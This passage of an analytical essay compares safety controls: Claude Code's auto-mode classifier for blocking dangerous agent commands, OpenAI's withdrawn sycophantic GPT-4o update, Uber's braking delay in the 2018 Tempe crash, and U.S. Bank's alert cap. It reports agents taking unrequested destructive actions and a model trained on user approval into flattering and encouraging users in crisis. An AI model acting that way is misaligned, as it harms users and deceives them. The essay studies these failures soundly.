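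Ji and colleagues also ran the same model on the same prompts with all checks off. It completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. This difference of four tasks out of 128 could be due to chance.

### Judging effects instead of commands

A later experiment suggests that a better detector could reduce both kinds of error. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a check that first runs each command in a sealed-off container and records what it did. A language model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If they don't, the system restores the container to its earlier state.

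The text of a command isn't always enough to tell whether it is safe to run. For example, "make clean" follows instructions stored in the project, so it can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Wu, Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless task that has the same request and command.

Both checks ran inside Claude Code with the same models. With auto mode's own classifier, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions of those tasks. With the new check, the figures were 6.9% and 2.0%. On SABER, a separate set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The classifier blocked only four harmless tasks and the new check blocked two, so the large drop in harm is more convincing than the drop in false positives.

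The agent and the model behind the classifier came from other companies, so these figures aren't the error rates of the service Anthropic sells, and the comparison with an unchecked agent doesn't measure that service either. On SABER, an unchecked agent caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and finished 57.4% safely, while the agent in auto mode finished 44.0% safely. The unchecked agent also ran in different software, which may account for part of the differences in harm and safe completion.

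### The evidence from August 2026

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip all checks. On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. By November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The change also affected people who had been reading the approval prompts, so Anthropic now had to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user's review.

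It published one controlled comparison and two observational ones:

| What Anthropic measured | Auto mode | Baseline | How the comparison works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands caught | 89% | 13.6%, by paid testers | Both judged the same commands |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm nobody asked for | 2.4% | 6.3%, in sessions with manual approval | Sessions already in one mode or the other |
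| Pull requests shipped | About 25% more | Not specified | Customers who had adopted auto mode |

For the controlled comparison, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937.

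Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If auto mode and a tester had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode caught alone. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during longer sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had seen at least 50 prompts.

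This is strong evidence that auto mode catches more of the obvious dangers than people who click through prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that conclusion on his blog but noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with a company's live database.

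Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this study. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March is not a substitute, because Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It now receives more information about the state of the project, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists many new kinds of action that it blocks. At least one rule is looser, because the classifier now usually allows changes sent directly to a project's main branch, which it blocked in March.

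How well people review also depends on the prompt and the setting. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw a prompt that restated the user's instructions and stated the action's consequences approved 24.2%.

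Even the conventional prompt did much better here than in Anthropic's study, probably because dangerous requests were so common and the session was so short. With the better prompt, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and the volunteers turned down 14.2% of the legitimate requests instead of 8.3%. At 33 seconds each, a developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them.

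### What the usage data can show

The observational figures come from real work, but other explanations for them are harder to rule out. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. The 6.3% and 2.4% are the shares of these sessions with unrequested harm rated 7 or higher, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database.

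These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and five in each contained serious harm. If Anthropic's systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

People also choose their mode to suit the work. One engineer at the software company Gusto told Anthropic that he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many people follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more work that can go badly wrong, and auto mode will look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic's figures don't adjust for either effect.

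The 25% increase in pull requests measures output, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the adopters with other customers or with their own earlier work.

Gusto also found that auto mode had blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each session contains 25 harmless actions of the kind Anthropic tested in March, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce a block in 9.5% of sessions. Almost all of the blocks Gusto saw could therefore be mistakes. To find out, somebody would have to read the blocked commands and count how many were dangerous.

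### Did fewer false positives make users safer?

The reasoning step made the classifier less protective, but whether it made users less safe depends on how they would have reacted to a check that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Some would have gone back to approving prompts by hand, where the paid testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and others would have skipped the checks entirely.

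The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, while the full check, which is less strict, missed 17%. A rough calculation suggests that the full check would still have stopped more harm overall if more than about 13% of users had abandoned the fast filter for manual prompts, or more than about 11% had abandoned it for no checks. This calculation combines results from different tests and assumes that users who leave face the same dangers as those who stay. Nobody has published the number who would have left, but a quarter of sessions were already skipping the checks.

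Anthropic could also have asked the user whenever the reasoning step would have released an action that the filter had flagged. In the worked example, users would get about 8,090 extra prompts a day and a chance to stop ten more harms. If they did no better than the paid testers, they would stop one or two. At $2 per prompt, each harm prevented would cost about $11,400, roughly seven times as much as letting the filter block the actions outright.

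The lower false positive rate probably made most users safer, because it made the check tolerable enough to replace habits that protected them much less. The tester study is the best evidence for this, although it tested the August classifier, not the March one. The gain comes from replacing prompts that users approved without reading, so it doesn't extend to people who read them. Someone who examines every command on a live system may well catch more than auto mode does, in which case the new default is a weaker control for them unless they switch it off.

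## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that passed its user tests

Deciding whether to release a model is also a safety control. It comes before any classifier or approval check, and it can keep a harmful model from reaching anyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Its mildest form is flattery. When somebody mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, the model also endorsed people's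 doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate its answers. These cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

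An invented example shows how a change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training moves the model toward flattery.

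*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate an answer within seconds of reading it, long before they find out whether the advice was good.

### The release review

OpenAI built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. It then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. A version known internally as HH won.

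| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects like suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred its answers and were likelier to return daily |
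| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model's behaviour feels in use | Some testers thought it slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release review. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could do harm with the model's help. Sycophancy harms the users themselves, who usually have no bad intentions.

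OpenAI could have tested the update for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal the problem because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on this test whether or not its answers were better.

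The only warning came from people. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the Times is right, the people who decided on the release may have been warned specifically about sycophancy.

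OpenAI released HH anyway, because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

When OpenAI decided to release the update, it had to weigh measurements from real users against the impressions of a few experts, which makes the decision easier to understand. OpenAI doesn't say how often such impressions had been right about earlier updates. If it had delayed every release that somebody disliked, it might have held back many good ones.

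The experts' doubts could justify a delay even if they were probably wrong. Suppose waiting for more tests costs $1 million and releasing a harmful update costs $20 million. To minimise its expected loss, OpenAI should wait once the estimated chance of harm reaches about 5%. Doubts from several experienced testers could easily raise the estimate that high, particularly when no other test covers the behaviour they are worried about.

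### What OpenAI restored

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. It was sycophantic too, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering and annoying. OpenAI had released HH because users approved of it, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further than GG because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

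The quick withdrawal of HH limited the damage. Developers who release software early often rely on being able to withdraw it, and this is a fair reason to accept more risk than they would with a product they can't recall. But withdrawal only helps with faults that people notice and object to. GG, which flattered users less blatantly, stayed in use.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases aren't limited to HH or GG, and they don't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

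### User approval in place of a capability benchmark

A classifier makes thousands of decisions a day, so a developer can measure its error rates and adjust its threshold. Release decisions are much rarer, and each applies to a whole model. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, far too few to estimate how often OpenAI's review approved a harmful version. Any harmful version that is approved also reaches every user at about the same time.

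User approval also differs from a capability benchmark. Users liked HH partly for its sycophancy, the behaviour that made it harmful, so a less sycophantic version would probably have scored lower.

The share of people who return each day, which had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, has a similar weakness. A spokesperson told the Times that the company watches this measure because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is true of most users, but people also return to things that are bad for them. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study shows that a high return rate can include many people who are doing badly, but not that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or unhappy people may simply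 use ChatGPT more.

Counting mental health crises in the A/B test would not have solved this. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a test group of 10,000 would include about seven such users. If a new version increased the number by half, the group would include ten or eleven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had by late 2025, the same increase would affect 280,000 more people. A test that scores the model's answers to prepared prompts can detect sycophancy much sooner, because it doesn't depend on users being harmed first.

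### The allegations about conversations on suicide

Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI had also weakened an older safety control, its rules for conversations about suicide, to keep people using ChatGPT. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The HH update played no part in his death because OpenAI released it two weeks later.

His parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues filed in October, sets out three versions of the rules:

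| Date | Rule for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Take extra care with self-harm as a risky situation; it is not on the list of disallowed content |

The complaint alleges that OpenAI came to see refusals as interruptions that shortened people's use of ChatGPT, and removed them to increase engagement. Edelson called this an "intentional decision" in an interview with Ostrovsky (2025) for *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*. If he is right, OpenAI loosened a control because it was reducing usage, which would be a clear case of permissive bias.

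The rules show what OpenAI changed but not why. OpenAI could also have had a safety reason, because a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. The 2022 rule was narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the complaint describes. Its wording covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.

The complaint also points out that Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February change. But it also says ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January, so of the two changes, only the one in May 2024 could have contributed to those discussions.

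Even the later rules told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, as Ostrovsky notes. The answers quoted in the complaint appear to break that rule, so part of the problem may be that the model didn't follow its instructions reliably. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites test results that fit this explanation. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test with single prompts but 73.5% on one with multi-turn conversations, though the second test may also have contained harder requests. A release review that relied on single prompts would have missed the weakness.

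OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It said in its court answer that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. These replies concern the cause of his death, not the company's reasons for changing the rules. Internal records from 2024 and early 2025 would be better evidence of those reasons than either side's public statements.

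The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among the cases a San Francisco court is handling together. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law.

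Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. The HH episode gives that claim some support, since HH won partly because users were more likely to return daily. But the same facts also fit OpenAI's explanation that it misread what users' approval meant, which involves no intent to manipulate.

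### The new release rules and later evidence

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release review. It also promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It would release some updates first to users who volunteered to give feedback, and would publish the known limitations of even minor updates. In training, it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

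The second promise matters most because it changes how OpenAI decides whether to release an update. A sycophancy test catches only sycophancy, but letting experts' doubts block a release can also catch problems that nobody has written a test for.

Later models did improve. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it said had made significant progress on sycophancy. Outside tests supported the related claim that GPT-5 responds better to people in distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at MIT found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but a weaker response to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

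OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company has since developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests suit the weakness the psychiatrists found, but the announcement gives no results. One of the 33 lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, a year after the HH episode. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he wrote about suicide. If that is true, the newer safeguards failed at least once, though a single case can't show how often they fail.

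A safer model is only indirect evidence that the new release rules work, because better training could have made it safer. The rules make a difference when users like a version and the testers object to it, as happened with HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no later case in which OpenAI held back such a version.

They do describe pressure in the other direction. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal he circulated was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Staff with that target have a reason to prefer whichever version brings more people back each day, as HH did.

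## The braking delay in Uber's self-driving car

Automatic emergency braking is a safety control for cars. A false positive occurs when it brakes hard for something like a shadow, and a false negative occurs when it fails to brake for a real obstacle. A needless hard stop can do more damage than a chatbot's mistaken refusal, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to reduce needless emergency stops from false alarms. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Investigators put most of the blame on the person supervising the car, so the delay was at most one cause among several.

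### From first detection to impact

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classed her as | Predicted path or response |
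|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around her |
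| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | The delay ends, a warning sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never recognized that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no rule for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. These failures took up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, and the deliberate braking delay took another second.

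The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

### The rules for emergency braking

Uber called the delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require the car to slow by more than 7 metres per second every second, about three-quarters of what its brakes could do on that road. It also applied if the braking force would have to build up faster than a set limit. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the hazard was still there after one second, the car followed one of two rules:

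- If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
- If not, it sounded a warning and slowed down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The second rule mattered at least as much as the delay. By the time the delay began, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. Without the delay, the car would only have given a warning and slowed gently one second earlier under the same rules.

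If the car had instead started braking at that moment, as hard as the limits allowed, the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It would not have fallen further because the braking force would have taken more than a second to build up. Under the looser build-up limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s, where pedestrians survive much more often.

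### Uber's reasons for waiting

Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The danger was real. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking.

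Brad Templeton's 4brad blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* compares this with early emergency braking systems, whose radar could not tell a bridge from a stopped car. A car that brakes hard under every bridge isn't fit for the road. Templeton suggests making the threshold depend on traffic, so that the car brakes readily when nobody is behind it and requires more certainty before braking when somebody is following closely. That would reduce the harm from false positives without making the car less careful on an empty road.

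The delay works like a higher threshold because the car acts only on alarms that last a full second. But it also weakens the response to every genuine alarm. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 60 feet in that second.

Uber relied on the operator to make up for the delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the investigation, calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. The delay is much easier to defend if the operator is attentive. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $1,000 on average, including occasional rear-end crashes, and hitting a pedestrian costs $10 million. If the operator would prevent 99% of the collisions that happen when the car doesn't brake, the average loss from not braking for one falls to $100,000, and the car should brake once the chance of a collision reaches about 1%. If the operator would prevent only two-thirds of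 them, the car should brake at about 0.03%.

On this trip, the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. People are bad at supervising a system that rarely fails, as Claude Code's approval prompts also showed. Uber had some warning of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

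The car gave the operator no signal when the delay began. Templeton sees no good reason for this, since a sound can't cause a rear-end crash. But frequent false warnings might have taught operators to ignore them. In Tempe, an earlier warning would have made little difference, because the operator had already looked up about 0.2 seconds after the delay began.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. It objected that Uber had combined the delay with the rule against braking to soften an impact, and had too few other protections.

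### What Volvo's emergency braking might have done

The Volvo's factory system, City Safety, could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching it off while Uber's computer drove, neither related to making the ride smoother. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might misread the other's signals. The car's brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them at once.

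After the crash, Volvo estimated what City Safety would have done. It simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, varying her speed and angle to fit the video. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

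This is a direct estimate of prevented harm, which neither a count of needless stops nor a comfort score can provide. But it is probably too favourable. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, even though it was night and Uber's software had repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was designed to respond to pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the system could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, so an impact below 10 mph would have required more braking than the system could provide.

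Physical tests support the more cautious conclusion that City Safety would very likely have made the impact less severe and may well have prevented it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a similar Volvo travelling at up to 37 mph could avoid an adult crossing the road.

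None of these tests measured how often City Safety would have braked unnecessarily on Uber's routes. The system was already on sale to the public, so it probably had few false alarms, but a full comparison would also need the false-alarm rate.

### Smoother rides and the chief executive's visit

Press reports suggest that Uber had other reasons for limiting hard braking. In November 2018, Business Insider published an investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit. They said the unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and wanted to impress him with a demonstration ride planned for about April 2018.

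In November 2017, according to Business Insider, the unit's product team set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later, but not the hard braking.

The timing suggests a connection, but the email gives a safety reason. According to the email, sudden manoeuvres are dangerous if the operator doesn't take over and other drivers aren't paying attention, so it is "better to suppress plans with emergency actions". One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, but that is a side effect and doesn't show that the engineers acted for that reason. Other employees blamed poor communication between teams rather than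 a deliberate choice.

The NTSB's findings don't mention the demonstration or the target for bad experiences. Its report's only explanation for the delay is Uber's concern about false alarms. The claim that Uber traded safety for comfort therefore rests on what anonymous employees said and on the order of two documents that the public hasn't seen in full.

There is better evidence that Uber's measures of progress could have encouraged such a trade. Autoblog (2017) described three of them from leaked documents: miles between interventions by the operator, between critical interventions, and between bad experiences such as jerky motion or hard braking. A critical intervention was one that prevented an injury or more than $5,000 of damage. The bad-experience measure has the same weakness as a capability benchmark. If it counts all hard braking, it gets worse when the car brakes hard for a pedestrian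 and improves when the car fails to brake. The count of critical interventions does reflect danger, but it includes only harm that the operator prevented, so the car's own emergency braking would get no credit there either.

Uber was also under pressure to increase the miles its cars drove between interventions. In March 2018, it was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles in Arizona, according to Wakabayashi's New York Times article *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (2018). Its competitor Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California, though the two companies may not have counted interventions in the same way. Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager, argued that this measure rewards operators for not taking over in unsafe situations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created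 "perverse incentives", Business Insider reports.

The NTSB mentions a related criticism of California's requirement that companies report how often their systems disengage and return control to the operator. A company can report fewer disengagements by raising the threshold at which the system gives up control, even if this makes the car less safe. A more cautious company will report more disengagements and appear to be further behind.

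### The probable cause and what Uber changed

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little to keep them attentive, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona had not overseen automated vehicle testing sufficiently. The board did not list the braking delay, but it found separately that Uber had increased the risks of testing on public roads by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable. It reached a similar conclusion about Uber's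 decision to switch off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

Uber stopped all road testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes:

- It shortened the delay in stages, checking the effect as it went, and then removed it.
- The car now braked hard even if this could only reduce the force of a collision, and the braking force could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system controls the brakes.
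- The software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Each car carried two operators again, and a camera raised an alert if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

When Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that Uber had fixed the faults behind this crash. It is much weaker evidence of how the software would perform in other situations, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

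Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result may not hold at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe. The better tracking probably helped too, since there is less reason to delay braking when the software makes fewer mistakes. Uber could have chosen the lower speed before the crash. A car can stop from 25 mph in less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph, so late braking is more useful and the driver behind has more time to react to a needless stop.

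## The cap on money-laundering alerts at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, the fifth largest bank in the United States in 2018, has admitted that it limited the alerts from its anti-money-laundering software because it had too few people to investigate them. For about five years, the bank's own tests showed that the limit was hiding activity it should have reported, and in 2012 it stopped the tests.

Most of the evidence comes from the bank's February 2018 settlement with the government, in which its parent company agreed a detailed statement of facts with the U.S. Department of Justice. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) covers many of the same facts. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the U.S. Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity and penalises banks that fail to file them.

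### From transaction to report

A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or if the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Law enforcement investigators can use these reports. No bank has enough staff to read every transaction, so software picks out the ones that people should examine.

U.S. Bank began using a program called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it, the Security Blanket, scored each transaction monthly on how unusual it was for that customer. The bank later added 22 rules, called Queries, that checked for particular signs of laundering. A high score or a match with a rule could raise an alert. An investigator then examined the customer's activity and either closed the alert or filed a suspicious activity report (SAR).

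A false positive in money-laundering monitoring takes up an investigator's time, but the customer usually never hears about it. If the monitoring misses suspicious activity, a false negative, that activity goes unreported. Because the money has often moved before anyone sees the alert, how much harm a suspicious activity report prevents depends on what the authorities do with it.

### A quota in place of a threshold

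A bank would normally decide how risky a transaction must look before someone examines it, then hire enough investigators to handle the resulting alerts. On the software vendor's advice, U.S. Bank instead set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew.

The stated reason for the cuts was that investigators' time was better spent on the Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That reasoning was sensible, but the bank also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts.

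A cap on alerts is riskier than a cap on false positives, because correct alerts count toward it too. Suppose 300 customers a month deserve a suspicious activity report, and the 500 alerts with the highest scores include 150 of them. The bank then doubles in size but keeps the quota. Now 600 customers deserve a report, and even if the 500 alerts include 200 of them, the bank misses two-thirds instead of half. Yet the share of alerts that lead to a report has risen from 30% to 40%, so the system appears more accurate.

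U.S. Bank recorded as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009, the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that the number of SARs would be 47% higher that year than in 2007, while staff had grown by only 15.6%. He called the team "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. He got no answer, and repeated the request in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two more investigators.

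Other practices also kept alerts from reaching an investigator. Once an account had triggered an alert, the Queries couldn't raise another on it for 90 days, however suspicious its activity became. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. In June 2013, the software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers (the list may include duplicates), and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

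A new officer took over the anti-money-laundering work in 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The system now appeared to be based on risk, but investigators got about the same number of alerts as before.

### Testing just below the cut-off

From at least 2007, the bank checked several Queries with below-threshold testing. Each month, staff took a small sample of items that had narrowly failed to raise an alert. Investigators examined them like ordinary alerts and decided whether each warranted a SAR. The bank then calculated the share that did.

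This share shows whether the threshold is in the right place. Examining an alert costs money whether or not it leads to a report, so the earlier rule for the best threshold changes slightly. If examining an alert costs r and missing a report causes a loss of L, an alert is worth examining when its chance of deserving a report is at least r / L. Alerts just below a well-chosen threshold should therefore be barely worth examining. If half of them deserve a report, the threshold is right only if the loss from a missed report is at most twice the cost of examining an alert.

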